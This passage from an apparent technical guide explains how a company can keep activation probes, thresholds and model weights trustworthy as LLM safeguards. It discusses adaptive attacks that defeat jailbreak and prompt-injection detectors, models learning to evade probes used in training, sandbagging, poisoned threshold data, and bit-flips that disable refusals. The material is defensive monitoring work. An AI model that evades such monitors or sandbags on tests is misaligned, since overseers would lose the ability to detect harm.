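Other defence papers found the same weakness. According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), adaptive attacks reduced the true-positive rates of existing detectors to close to zero. *BASIS* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, held up better. Attacks on its probes weakened it, but the full cascade still gave useful protection and blocked every attack in some conditions. Each condition had only 50 samples, so an attack with a true success rate of several percent could still have failed on all of them.

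The company cannot rely on the number of flags to notice that attackers have adapted. If the probe's detection rate in the earlier example fell from 90% to 42%, the number of flags would drop only from 10,089 to 10,041, because nearly all of them are false positives.

### Give the testers feedback

The company should run separate tests for attackers with different levels of access, because a probe that fails against someone who has its weights may still work against customers.

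| What the testers have | Whom they represent | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|
| The ordinary service, where they can see which answers arrive | Customers | A claim about the hosted model under a stated number of attempts |
| The service and the probe's scores | Someone who can read the logs, or a customer if the service reveals scores | A decision about how closely to guard the scores |
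| The weights of the model and the probe | A thief, an insider, or anyone after an open release | A worst case for the alarm |

In each round of testing, attackers should be free to change their approach after every attempt. The company should keep the probe and threshold fixed during the round, or it will not know which version the result describes. It can then train the probe on the successful attacks and test again with new people. Cunningham and colleagues similarly evaluated their probe only on attacks by people whose work was not in its training data. They also found that giving attackers sample questions and the marking scheme led to more useful submissions.

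An attack should count as successful only if the tester gets a harmful answer that nothing blocked. Evading the probe is not enough, because the model may still refuse or give a useless reply. The test report should state how many harmful behaviours had at least one successful attack, how many attempts and hours the testing took, and the false-positive rate at the same threshold. Without the false-positive rate, a developer could pass the test with a probe that flags nearly everything.

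If the probe fails only when testers have its weights, it can still be worth using on a hosted model. The company should then keep the weights and scores confidential, limit repeated attempts and act on accounts that the probe flags often.

### Check whether the probe detects harm

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. If the harmful examples are also longer, ruder or from a different source, the probe may learn those differences instead. It can then flag harmless users who write that way and miss attackers who do not.

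Liu and colleagues say only that their probes detect features "correlated with harmful prompting". Their harmful training examples came from an existing collection of explicit text, and the harmless examples were domestic scenes written by GPT-4o, so the two sets differed in source and style as well as harm. The detector also worked on text from other collections, which suggests it had learned more than how to tell the two training sources apart.

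*Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) found a clearer failure in a probe for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. The probe perfectly separated a model fine-tuned to sandbag from the original model, but it had learned to detect fine-tuning, and it also flagged 99.0% and 99.5% of examples from two models with harmless fine-tuning. Training a new probe against a matched harmless model fixed this within one training run. On three new pairs of models, however, the chance that the new probe scored a sandbagging example above a harmless one was 16%, 13% and 49%, compared with 50% for guessing.

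The company can check its own probe in several ways:

- **Matched examples.** Write harmless requests on the same topic as the harmful ones, with similar vocabulary, length and format. Google's selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about computer security, which suggests that it responds partly to the topic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text, had a wider gap, at 0.3% and 14.1%.
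- **New sources.** Leave all the examples from one source, language or writing style out of training, then test on them. A large drop suggests that the probe relied on features of the other sources.
- **Refusals.** Compare the scores for a harmful request, a refusal and a helpful answer. If the probe scores the refusal as high as the answer, it may be detecting the subject of the conversation.
- **Removal.** In a test copy, remove the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If nothing changes, the model may not use that direction, although later layers can sometimes rebuild what the test removed.

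A probe that fails the removal test may still be a useful detector, just as smoke is a useful sign of fire without causing it. Relying on such a probe is riskier when attackers adapt, because they may be able to change the signal it detects without giving up the harmful request. The other three checks matter more for deciding whether to deploy a probe, since they measure the mistakes that users and attackers would encounter.

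### Keep probe scores out of training

Models trained against a probe can learn to evade it, which is why the threat model excluded probe scores from the training reward. If developers penalised flagged answers and the flag rate fell, they would not know whether the model had become safer or the probe had stopped working.

Developers can create the same pressure less directly if they train several versions of a model and repeatedly choose the one the probe flags least often. This may select for models that evade the probe as well as for safer ones. Developers should instead choose by how harmful the answers are, as judged by people or a separate grader, and use the probe's results only as a reason to investigate.

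Some evidence suggests that careful training can avoid the problem. A research summary on FAR.AI's *All Publications* page reports that penalizing detected deception suppressed evasion when combined with a strong enough penalty for moving away from the original model. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe's scores could be useful in training. A developer who uses a probe's scores in training needs a second detector that has had no influence on the training, and should test both on answers whose harm people have judged independently.

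Our company does not train the main model, but if it sends flagged conversations to its licensor as training examples of what to avoid, the probe's decisions will help shape the next version of the model. Before sending those conversations, the company should have people label them and should add harmful ones that the probe missed.

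## Keep a probe's threshold valid when the model changes

When our company installs new weights from its licensor, the probe and its threshold stay the same, but the activations now come from a model the probe was not trained on. The probe may still score harmful requests higher than harmless ones, while the old threshold now misses too many harmful requests or flags too many harmless ones. The most common measure of a probe's quality cannot reveal this problem because it does not depend on the threshold.

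### What AUROC leaves out

*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose four harmless requests score 0, 1, 2 and 3, and four harmful ones score 2.5, 4, 5 and 6. The harmful request scores higher in 15 of the 16 harmful-harmless pairs, so AUROC is 0.94. A threshold of 3.2 flags three harmful requests and no harmless ones. If a model update adds 1 to every score, the order and AUROC stay the same, but the threshold now also flags one harmless request. If the update subtracts 2 instead, AUROC still doesn't change, but the threshold flags only one of the four harmful requests.

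Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, built a larger artificial case in which shifting every score left AUROC unchanged but lowered accuracy at the fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%.

A probe with a high AUROC can have a poor threshold even when the model has not changed. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict whether an AI agent will carry out an instruction hidden in its tools' output. With its threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, one probe with an AUROC of 0.92 detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other detectors, set to allow 10%, raised false alarms on 18.7% and 20.0% of new cases.

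### What 16 updates did to a 1% threshold

Shire and Kim measured the effect of real updates. They trained probes on one public model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the model's successor. They tested 16 updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, for a total of 18 comparisons. They called a threshold too strict if its false-positive rate at least doubled and too lax if the rate at least halved.

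In the first phase of the study, the threshold became too strict in eight of nine comparisons. In the second, it became too strict in two of nine and too lax in one. The false-positive rate rose most when Mistral-7B's chat version replaced its base version, from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that comparison and changed by no more than that in the other 17.

The table shows five of the updates. The ratios are averages over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts, so the first is not exactly 15.12 divided by 1.01.

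| Update | False-positive rate, new / old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, 8B base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, 8B chat | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Tulu 3, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

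The last row shows the most dangerous case for a safeguard. The probe lost half its detections, but its mistaken flags almost disappeared, so an operator who looked only at complaints and workload would probably think the update had improved the probe.

Shire and Kim call a result *registered* if they committed a rule or prediction for it to their own repository, normally before the result existed, and *descriptive* otherwise. The counts above are descriptive because Shire and Kim classified the comparisons after seeing all the scores, and chose the cut-offs of double and half after seeing the first ones.

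The two phases can't show which kinds of update are riskier, because too much differed between them. In the first, the updates started from base models and mostly turned them into chat models, and the prompts had no chat format. The second mostly compared successive chat models and used each one's own chat format. The datasets differed too, and only the second phase used a registered rule to choose its updates. Our company's updates resemble those in the second phase, but it can't rely on three failures in nine as an estimate of its own failure rate. When Shire and Kim had the second-phase probes read only the last token position instead of averaging over the user's message, no threshold became too strict, but two became too lax that hadn't with averaging. They also chose new layers for that test, so the change of position may not be the only cause.

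### How far the scores have to move

A small shift in the harmless scores can cause a large rise in the false-positive rate because the threshold sits in the tail of those scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution and an update moves only their mean, a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations is enough to raise the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. The threshold is 2.32 standard deviations above the mean at the first rate and 1.03 above it at the second.

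For a service with a million harmless prompts a day, mistaken flags would rise from about 10,100 to 151,200. In a cascade like those in the previous section, the second classifier would receive 15 times as many harmless prompts as its operators planned for.

Updates also change how widely the scores spread. If the new mean is μ₁, the new standard deviation is σ₁ and the old threshold is T, then

new false-positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ₁) / σ₁)

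where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Say the old scores had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with T = 2.33 for a rate of 1%. If the mean rises to 0.5, the rate becomes 3.4%. If the standard deviation also rises to 1.2, it becomes 6.4%.

Shire and Kim tested this explanation without assuming a normal distribution. They shifted and stretched the old scores to match the new mean and spread, then counted how many passed the threshold. In the second phase, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of 63 comparisons at various layers, compared with 73.0% when they shifted only the mean. Both results met registered predictions. But many of those rates had hardly moved, and among the 22 comparisons with a clear change, the figures were 77.3% and 40.9%. The method needs scores from the updated model, so it can only explain a change after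 the fact.

### Checks that need no new labels

After an update, the company can run its stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many pass the old threshold. It can also put the mean and standard deviation of their scores into the formula above and compare the estimated false-positive rate with the old one. Shire and Kim tried both methods on 156 first-phase comparisons across many layers. On the same comparisons, they tried a rule based on AUROC, and also a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for any difference between the old and new score distributions. "Damaged" here means that the false-positive rate at least doubled or halved.

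| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or more, or below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Rate estimated from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of stored prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The last test catches the most damage but also flags nearly half of the harmless changes. The direct count is the simplest of the four tests and does about as well as the estimate, so the company should use it if it has enough prompts.

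Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many that is:

n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

Here p is the target rate and r is the relative error the operator can accept. To measure a 1% rate to within a quarter of its value, the company needs 4 / (0.0625 × 0.01) = 6,400 prompts. For a 0.1% rate it needs 64,000. With only 1,000 prompts, the measured rate for a threshold with a true rate of 1% could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%.

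The prompts also have to be independent, since the company learns much less from a hundred messages in one conversation than from a hundred separate requests. Gao calculates that setting a threshold with a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence, takes at least 59 independent harmless cases. The same formula gives 299 for a 1% rate. Gao also warns against measuring the false-alarm rate for one unit, such as a step, when the mistakes matter for another, such as a whole task. If a probe has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, it will interrupt about 40% of harmless ten-step tasks.

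Comparing the two models' internals is a poor substitute for these checks. On a standard 0-to-1 similarity measure, the Llama 3 and 3.1 base models scored at least 0.993 at every layer tested, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled. The angle between the old and new probe directions isn't much help either. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that rotations of 30° to 35° came with AUROC changes of about 0.01 or less.

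### Reset the threshold or realign the activations

The repair that takes the least work is to rescore the stored harmless prompts on the changed model and compute a new threshold from those scores. In the nine first-phase comparisons, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

Resetting the threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. For the Mistral update in the table's first row, the probe flagged 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset. Between the update and the reset, it flagged 79.1% of harmful prompts, but also 15% of harmless ones.

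Resetting the threshold works best when the update has shifted the scores without weakening the signal. In Varshney's artificial data, it recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift but only 17% to 37% when the signal had weakened. To tell the two cases apart, Varshney recommends fitting a line that predicts each prompt's new score from its old one. A pure shift moves the line without changing its slope, while a weaker signal should flatten it.

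Berlin extends the reset to a whole scale of scores. Each release gets its own conversion table, so that a converted score of 0.3 always means a 1% false-positive rate and 0.5 always means 0.1%. A company whose other software also uses the probe's score can then keep that software's rules the same. In a test on credit-card fraud, the threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate flagged 0.1005% of new harmless transactions. Berlin judges detection separately, since even a useless detector can have a perfectly calibrated false-positive rate.

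The other repair is *realignment*, which fits a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, using the same prompts in both. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), all 111 probes that needed repair either recovered half of their lost AUROC or got back above 0.70 after realignment. Shire and Kim tested whether the old threshold still worked after realignment. The false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with a flexible map, and in 13 of 27 with a map restricted to rotations and reflections. A company that realigns activations therefore still has to measure the false-positive rate and will often have to reset the threshold.

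In Duan's results, fine-tuning harmed a probe's ranking far more often than quantisation did. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of cases after fine-tuning, compared with 1.9% after quantisation. Even a modest fall in AUROC can mean a large loss of detection at a strict threshold. Over all the updates, the typical probe for harmful requests lost 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points of detection at a 1% false-positive rate. Each customer's fine-tuned copy therefore needs its own check, even if the training was meant to make it safer. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model on safety data, its threshold moved much further off target than after training on general instructions, and it was furthest off after the shortest run.

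A probe can also be designed to transfer better. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes activations by their relation to a set of anchor examples instead of their raw coordinates. Probes built this way kept more of their performance after updates than standard probes. They still failed occasionally, even when the new model contained the necessary information, so they still need a check.

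### Protect the data behind the threshold

As the section on threat models described, contaminating ten of 1,000 stored prompts made the probe miss almost everything. Ten were enough because, with a 1% target, the ten or so highest scores determine the threshold.

Recent customer traffic is a risky replacement for stored prompts, even without an attacker. Shire and Kim tested a method that keeps the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled traffic before and after an update. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% between the two samples, the new threshold was so high that the probe flagged only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

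Testing only with clean harmless prompts can miss a hostile update that weakens the probe's detection of a single topic. In Shire and Kim's tests, the AUROC rule and the estimated false-positive rate both missed such updates in three of five training runs for one of the three targeted categories. A check on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category caught all three models from those runs.

The labelled check is promising, but Shire and Kim designed it after scoring the attacks, and no attacker tried to get around it. It also gave only a rough idea of how much detection had fallen. It works only for the categories it includes and only while the prompts stay secret.

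### Use a second classifier to notice drift

Stored prompts can't show how the probe handles new kinds of traffic between updates. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested two ways to monitor this on classifiers that read text.

The first compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference sample. It detected 86.8% of 800 simulated changes without a false alarm, typically within about 40 requests when it used 100 scores. This test was fairly easy because most of the new inputs were harmful and the reference was harmless. On ordinary traffic that included code and creative writing, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on representative traffic reduced it to 2.6%.

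The second method flags inputs on which two classifiers disagree. Leong took 49 inputs that an attack on one classifier had brought below its threshold. Comparing that classifier with a second one that the attack had not targeted exposed 37 of them, and the best choice of second classifier exposed 46. In a separate test where both models detected the harm, disagreement flagged only 1 of 50 harmful inputs. Disagreement also doesn't reveal harm that both classifiers miss, which is the more serious case.

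Leong varied the inputs and kept the classifiers fixed, so these figures don't measure how well disagreement detects a bad model update. There is still good reason to use it for that, because a text classifier's scores don't depend on the main model's activations. If the probe and the text classifier start to disagree about the same stored prompts after an update, the probe is the likely cause.

In the company's cascade, the second classifier receives only traffic the probe has flagged, so it can't reveal what the probe misses. The company should also send it a random sample of unflagged traffic. With 100 harmful exchanges in a million, as in the previous section's example, a daily sample of 1,000 would contain one harmful exchange about every ten days. Disagreements between the probe and the classifier on live traffic will therefore mostly reveal changes in how the probe treats harmless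 exchanges, and the labelled prompts remain the better test of how well it detects harmful ones.

Leong recommends measuring how much disagreement is normal on harmless traffic, using that level to set the alarm, and responding only when the disagreement persists. The software also has to treat a missing score as a fault. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens, none returned a valid score in 100 attempts, and the software recorded a default score for each empty reply.

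### A procedure for each update

The company's security team should own the reference data, and the people who train the probe or install updates should not be able to edit it. Two people should have to approve any change. The data consists of two separate sets of 6,400 harmless prompts, drawn from every kind of traffic the service handles, and at least 100 labelled harmful prompts for each topic. The harmful prompts must never go to the licensor or into training. The company has to keep the prompts themselves, because old scores alone are no use with a new model.

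For each update, and for each fine-tuned copy, the team then works through these steps:

1. Confirm that the files came from the licensor, as the next section explains.
2. Run all the reference prompts through the new model, with the same chat format, numerical precision and inference code that customers will use.
3. Count how many harmless prompts pass the old threshold, and record the change.
4. If the rate has moved, set a new threshold on the first harmless set and measure its false-positive rate on the second.
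5. Measure detection for each topic at the threshold that will go live, and compare it with the last approved release.
6. Repeat the measurements for the whole cascade, including any other rule that uses the probe's score.

The team should write the release rules before it sees the results. For a probe with a 1% target, they might look like this:

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The reference data differ from the approved copy | Block, restore the data and start again |
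| Any prompt has no score | Block until engineers find the fault |
| The false-positive rate on the second harmless set is outside 0.6% to 1.4% | Block and investigate |
| Detection for any topic is more than 10 points lower | Block, and investigate the update before retraining the probe |
| All checks pass | Release the weights and threshold together |

The range in the third row allows for chance variation in both harmless sets, which together can move the measured rate by about 35% of its value. The 10-point limit is a judgement, but a much smaller limit would block many good updates because, as in the tests of steering vectors, chance can move a rate measured on 100 prompts by three points or more.

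A threshold belongs to one version of the model. If the company returns to the old weights, it has to restore the old threshold at the same time.

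## Verify that the running model is the approved one

The company's tests and settings lose their value if its servers run a different model from the one it approved, whether because somebody replaced the approved model or because a memory fault altered it. The model can be changed at any stage between training and sending an answer to the customer.

| Stage | How a change could enter | What could reveal it |
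|---|---|---|
| Between training and publication | An insider edits the weights | A signature made as soon as training ends |
| Storage and download | Someone replaces a file on the download site or on its way to the user | A check of the developer's signature after the download |
| Conversion to another format or precision | The software makes an error, or someone alters its output | Tests against the original |
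| Loading | The server loads an old or altered file | A second signature check just before loading |
| Server start-up | Someone has changed the system software | A signed report of what the machine started with |
| Running | A fault or an intruder changes numbers in memory | Error correction and repeated self-tests |

### Hashes and signatures

Most of these checks rely on a cryptographic hash, the short file fingerprint introduced in the section on threat models. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one weight changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If the company's copy has the same hash as the developer's, the company can treat the two as identical.

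With a digital signature, the hash no longer has to come from a separate trusted source. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed this exact file. The company still has to confirm whose key it is, and anyone who steals the private key can sign any file.

A model also comes with configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard that puts the hashes of all these files in a signed list called a manifest. The company would then notice if the right weights arrived with an altered configuration. It can also make its own manifest that adds the steering vector, its strength α, the probe and its threshold τ.

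*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends signing the model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It also recommends checking the signature after download and again immediately before loading. Google (2025) recommends the signing service Sigstore partly because it prevents a developer from quietly giving different users different versions.

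Developers can sign other claims too, such as which data they used or what score the model reached on a safety test. The signature shows who made the claim and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the claim is true. CoSAI says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness. A model that learned a hidden behaviour from poisoned training data can still have a valid signature. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries similarly state in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* that a hash or signature cannot reveal changes made to training data before its publication.

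The agencies also warn that some model file formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. Research from 2025 found that people were still uploading malicious files of this kind to popular sharing platforms without security checks flagging them. The guidance recommends weights-only formats, which rarely have significant drawbacks.

Converting a model to store its weights less precisely changes every hash, so the original signature no longer matches. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times, and that any contributor along the way could introduce harmful behaviour. It is safer for the company to verify the original, convert it on its own machines and sign the result than to download a version that a stranger has converted.

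### The server and its hardware

A signature check is only as reliable as the software that performs it. *Secure boot* protects that software while the machine starts. Code built into the hardware checks the signature of the first program, which checks the next, and so on up to the operating system. If a check fails, the machine does not run that program. Secure boot therefore shows that the machine started with signed software, but that software may still have flaws that an intruder can exploit after start-up.

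*Remote attestation* lets someone check remotely which software a machine started with. The hardware measures the software as it loads and signs the measurements with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The company then compares the measurements with approved values. The weights usually load after these launch measurements are taken, so the approved software must check the model's manifest before loading the model. The company can also encrypt the weights and release the key only to a server whose measurements match the approved values.

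In the threat model, the cloud provider could change every asset. *Confidential computing* is meant to remove most of that access. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a system in which the processor keeps the company's virtual machine in encrypted memory that the provider's software cannot read or alter. The protection extends to the GPU and to the links between GPUs. It does not stop the company's own engineers, who work inside the protected area, from setting α to zero.

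Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, measured how much the protection slows a system by running the same workloads on the same machine with it on and off. When answering requests, well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their speed, while some ordinary configurations lost 30% to 40%. Training on eight GPUs lost 10% to 13% of its speed.

The large slowdowns come mostly from sending many small commands to the GPU. Each command crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds, and the test program needed about 181 commands to produce one token. The program ran 2.41 times slower than without protection when it sent these commands one at a time, but only 1.04 times slower when the software recorded them once and replayed them as a group. The study assumed the system was secure and did not measure how long attestation takes.

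### Changes after loading

None of the checks so far would detect a number that changes in the GPU's memory after loading. Radiation, electrical interference, or another program that uses the same memory in a damaging way can cause such faults. *GPUHammer* (2025), the first demonstration of deliberate faults of this kind on an NVIDIA GPU, reduced the accuracy of some models by up to 80%. Other researchers have found that changing a few stored bits can disable a language model's refusals.

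The standard defence is error-correcting code (ECC) memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data. On these workstation GPUs, one extra byte for every 16 bytes lets the hardware correct one wrong bit and detect two. This takes up 6.25% of the memory and can slow the GPU by up to 10%. NVIDIA recommended ECC as the main defence in 2025, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that deliberate faults can overcome it on some workstation GPUs.

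NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026 and now tells operators not to treat ECC as a complete defence, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a computing network for researchers. It also advises them to turn on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of the host's memory a GPU can reach, and to review who shares each GPU. NVIDIA recommends data-centre products where security matters most. Lin and colleagues found faults on four workstation models, the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but none on the GPUs they tested that use HBM, the type of memory common in data centres.

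Renting whole GPUs prevents other customers from running programs on them, but the company also pays for any capacity it leaves idle. Operators should also watch for corrected errors, unexpected resets and memory rows that the GPU has retired. Alerts should trigger on an early rise in corrected errors, because the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

Hashing the weights again in memory would reveal any change to them, but it is slow. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each occupies 140 GB, which takes 14 seconds to read at 10 GB per second. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) uses a quicker test. It runs a fixed text through the model, generates one token and compares the final layer's output with a stored copy. A changed weight usually alters that output because later layers pass the change on. With a text of about 200 tokens, the test caught more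 than 94% of single-bit changes and nearly all larger ones, and added about 1% to 7.7% to the running time. LM-Fix also stores extra data that lets it repair damaged weights over 100 times faster than reloading the model.

Tahmasivand and colleagues run the test after the model generates each answer and before they release it. Testing once an hour takes less computation, but an altered model could then answer customers for up to an hour before the next test. The same test can reveal a missing steering vector if the company runs the fixed text with steering on and also compares the probe's score. An intruder who controls the inference code could still return the stored result, so a separate machine should choose among several texts and do the comparison.

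Another approach, used in *SILK* (2026), stores a code in some of the weights' least important bits. The code depends on a secret key, so someone without the key cannot alter a weight and update the code to match. Placing the code at fixed positions raised a small model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 29.5%. Choosing the positions carefully and adjusting other weights to compensate reduced the increase to 0.07%.

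Faults can also occur in the arithmetic. Suppose the software multiplies two matrices:

A = [1 2; 3 4], W = [1 0; 2 1], AW = [5 2; 11 4]

The columns of A add up to (4, 6), and multiplying this row by W gives (16, 6), which matches the column totals of AW. If a fault turns the 11 in AW into 12, the first total becomes 17 and no longer matches. If a weight in W was already wrong, both calculations would use it and the totals would still match, so the weights need a separate check. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes that checking every layer adds substantial overhead because inference already spends much of its time moving data through memory, so its method protects only selected layers.

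Many servers also save the intermediate results of attention for text that several requests share, such as the developer's standing instructions. A fault in this saved data can affect every request that uses it, even if the weights are correct. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of this data when the server saves it and again before each use. If the hashes differ, the server discards the block and computes it again.

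### When there is no trusted original

If a company has only a modified copy of a model and no signed original to compare it with, it can look for signs that somebody has removed the safety training. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) presents AMS, a Google Cloud tool that does this in 10 to 40 seconds on a GPU.

AMS runs 16 pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, for each of three safety concepts. It finds the direction between the two groups' average activations, as in the first section's example, and measures how far apart the groups lie along it:

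separation = (mean of harmful group − mean of harmless group) / pooled standard deviation

If the means are 6 and 2 and the standard deviation is 1, the separation is 4. A model passes if its separation is above 3.5 and gets a warning if it is between 2 and 3.5. If it is below 2, AMS reports that it found no safety training. Messenger tested 14 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and also sent each one 20 harmful requests. The table gives the separation for harmful content.

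| Models | Separation | Harmful requests answered | Flagged by AMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six ordinary chat models | 4.55 to 8.37 | 5% to 57% | None |
| One ordinary chat model, Mistral-7B v0.3 | 1.39 | 95% | Yes |
| Two models with pretraining only | 0.48 and 0.69 | 88% and 75% | Both |
| Three models with refusals removed | 1.32 to 3.33 | 82% to 95% | All |
| Two other models with refusals removed | 4.54 and 5.45 | 100% and 97% | Neither |

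To estimate how well the thresholds would work on a new model, Messenger set them using 13 models, classified the remaining one, and repeated this for all 14. AMS classified 10 of the 14 (71%) correctly. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 92%. Passing every model would have classified seven (50%) correctly, which is within that interval. More relevant to the company's purpose, AMS caught three of the five models with refusals removed, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because many of the models are related.

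Two of the four errors are debatable. AMS flagged the Mistral model, which was labelled as an ordinary chat model but answered nearly everything, and it gave one altered Llama model a more severe rating than its label. Counting both as correct would give 12 of 14, but would mean changing the marking scheme after seeing the results.

The individual scores are uncertain too. When Messenger resampled the 16 pairs, the typical 95% interval for a separation was 3.4 units wide, and 26 of the 42 intervals included the pass mark of 3.5. AMS also picks the direction that best separates its own examples, which raises the scores. Messenger therefore recommends using the lower end of the interval, but only two of the seven ordinary chat models would then pass.

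The two models that AMS missed had changed in different ways. In one, based on Gemma, the direction between harmful and harmless requests had turned, but the two groups were still far apart. Messenger counts this model as caught by a second test, which compares the direction with the original model's. That test needs a trusted original, and its result here is not clear-cut. At the layer AMS selects, the cosine similarity was 0.83, above the stated minimum of 0.8, and the separation had changed by about 15%, less than the stated maximum of 20%. The similarity fell to 0.70 only in some middle layers.

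The other model, a fine-tuned Llama, kept both its direction and its separation, so neither test could detect the change. The 20 harmful requests exposed both models within minutes. On this evidence, AMS is a useful extra check but should not be the only basis for accepting a model.

### Why good behaviour in tests is not enough

Most acceptance tests, which a buyer runs before using a model, consist of sending it requests and judging the answers. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model could pass such tests and still be unusually easy to push into harmful behaviour. They altered three small models so that the altered versions refused harmful requests at least as often as the originals. A probe trained on the original model's activations also could not distinguish the altered versions from the originals, but tests that changed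 the models' internal states or weights could.

| Test (original → altered) | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain requests | 0% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 13% → 5% |
| Harmful answers after a small, targeted change to the activations | 3% → 54% | 9% → 86% | 48% → 82% |
| Steps of harmful fine-tuning until at least 80% of answers were harmful | 10 → 5 | 17 → 5 | 25 → 5 |

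Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time, so the altered models were not simply fragile. Because the researchers checked the fine-tuned models only every five steps, the altered ones may have failed even sooner.

An acceptance test based on behaviour alone is therefore evidence only about how the same unchanged model responds to similar requests. It cannot show how the model will behave after a customer fine-tunes it or someone adds a steering vector. Users who can only send prompts have fewer ways to attack the model, but they may also find an altered version easier to attack. Jiang and colleagues tried an automated prompt attack only on Llama, where it succeeded on 52% of requests with the altered version and 16% with the original.

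A buyer should add tampering tests like those described earlier, but the results are hard to interpret without a trusted original. After the internal change, the unaltered Qwen model gave harmful answers 48% of the time, close to the 54% for the altered Gemma model, so no single pass mark would suit both. The best substitute for the original is a trusted model of the same family and size.

Jiang and colleagues built their altered models deliberately and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. They ran the same tests on four released models with normal safety training and found no large weakness. But one of the four, Qwen2.5-7B, gave harmful answers to 16 of 60 requests after a targeted change, compared with 8 after a random one.

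### Checklist for a downloaded model

Suppose our company wants to try an open-weight chat model with 8 billion parameters. A volunteer has published a 4-bit version, and the original developer has published a signed full-precision version. The results below are invented.

| Check | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a signature from the developer, using a key listed on the developer's own site? | Only for the full-precision version | Download that version instead of the volunteer's |
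| Do all the files match the signed manifest? | The weights match, but a configuration file does not | Stop, and download again from the developer |
| Does the second download match, and does it use a weights-only format? | Yes | Copy it to an isolated test machine |
| Does the company's own 4-bit conversion behave like the original? | Harmful answers rise from 4.0% to 4.3% on 1,000 requests, within chance | Continue |
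| Does the converted model resist tampering about as well as the original? | Yes | Continue |
| Do the steering vector and probe suit this model? | Not yet | Recompute the vector, retrain the probe and set a new threshold |
| Has everything passed? | Yes | Two people approve a manifest of the model, vector, probe and settings, and the company signs it |

If only the volunteer's version existed, the company would have no reference for the first two checks. It could run AMS, a broad set of harmful requests and tampering tests, and compare the results with a trusted relative of the model. A bad result would be a good reason to reject the volunteer's version, but good results would not rule out alterations that these tests miss.

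### Checklist for a hosted model

Now suppose the approved model runs on four servers that the company rents from a cloud provider.

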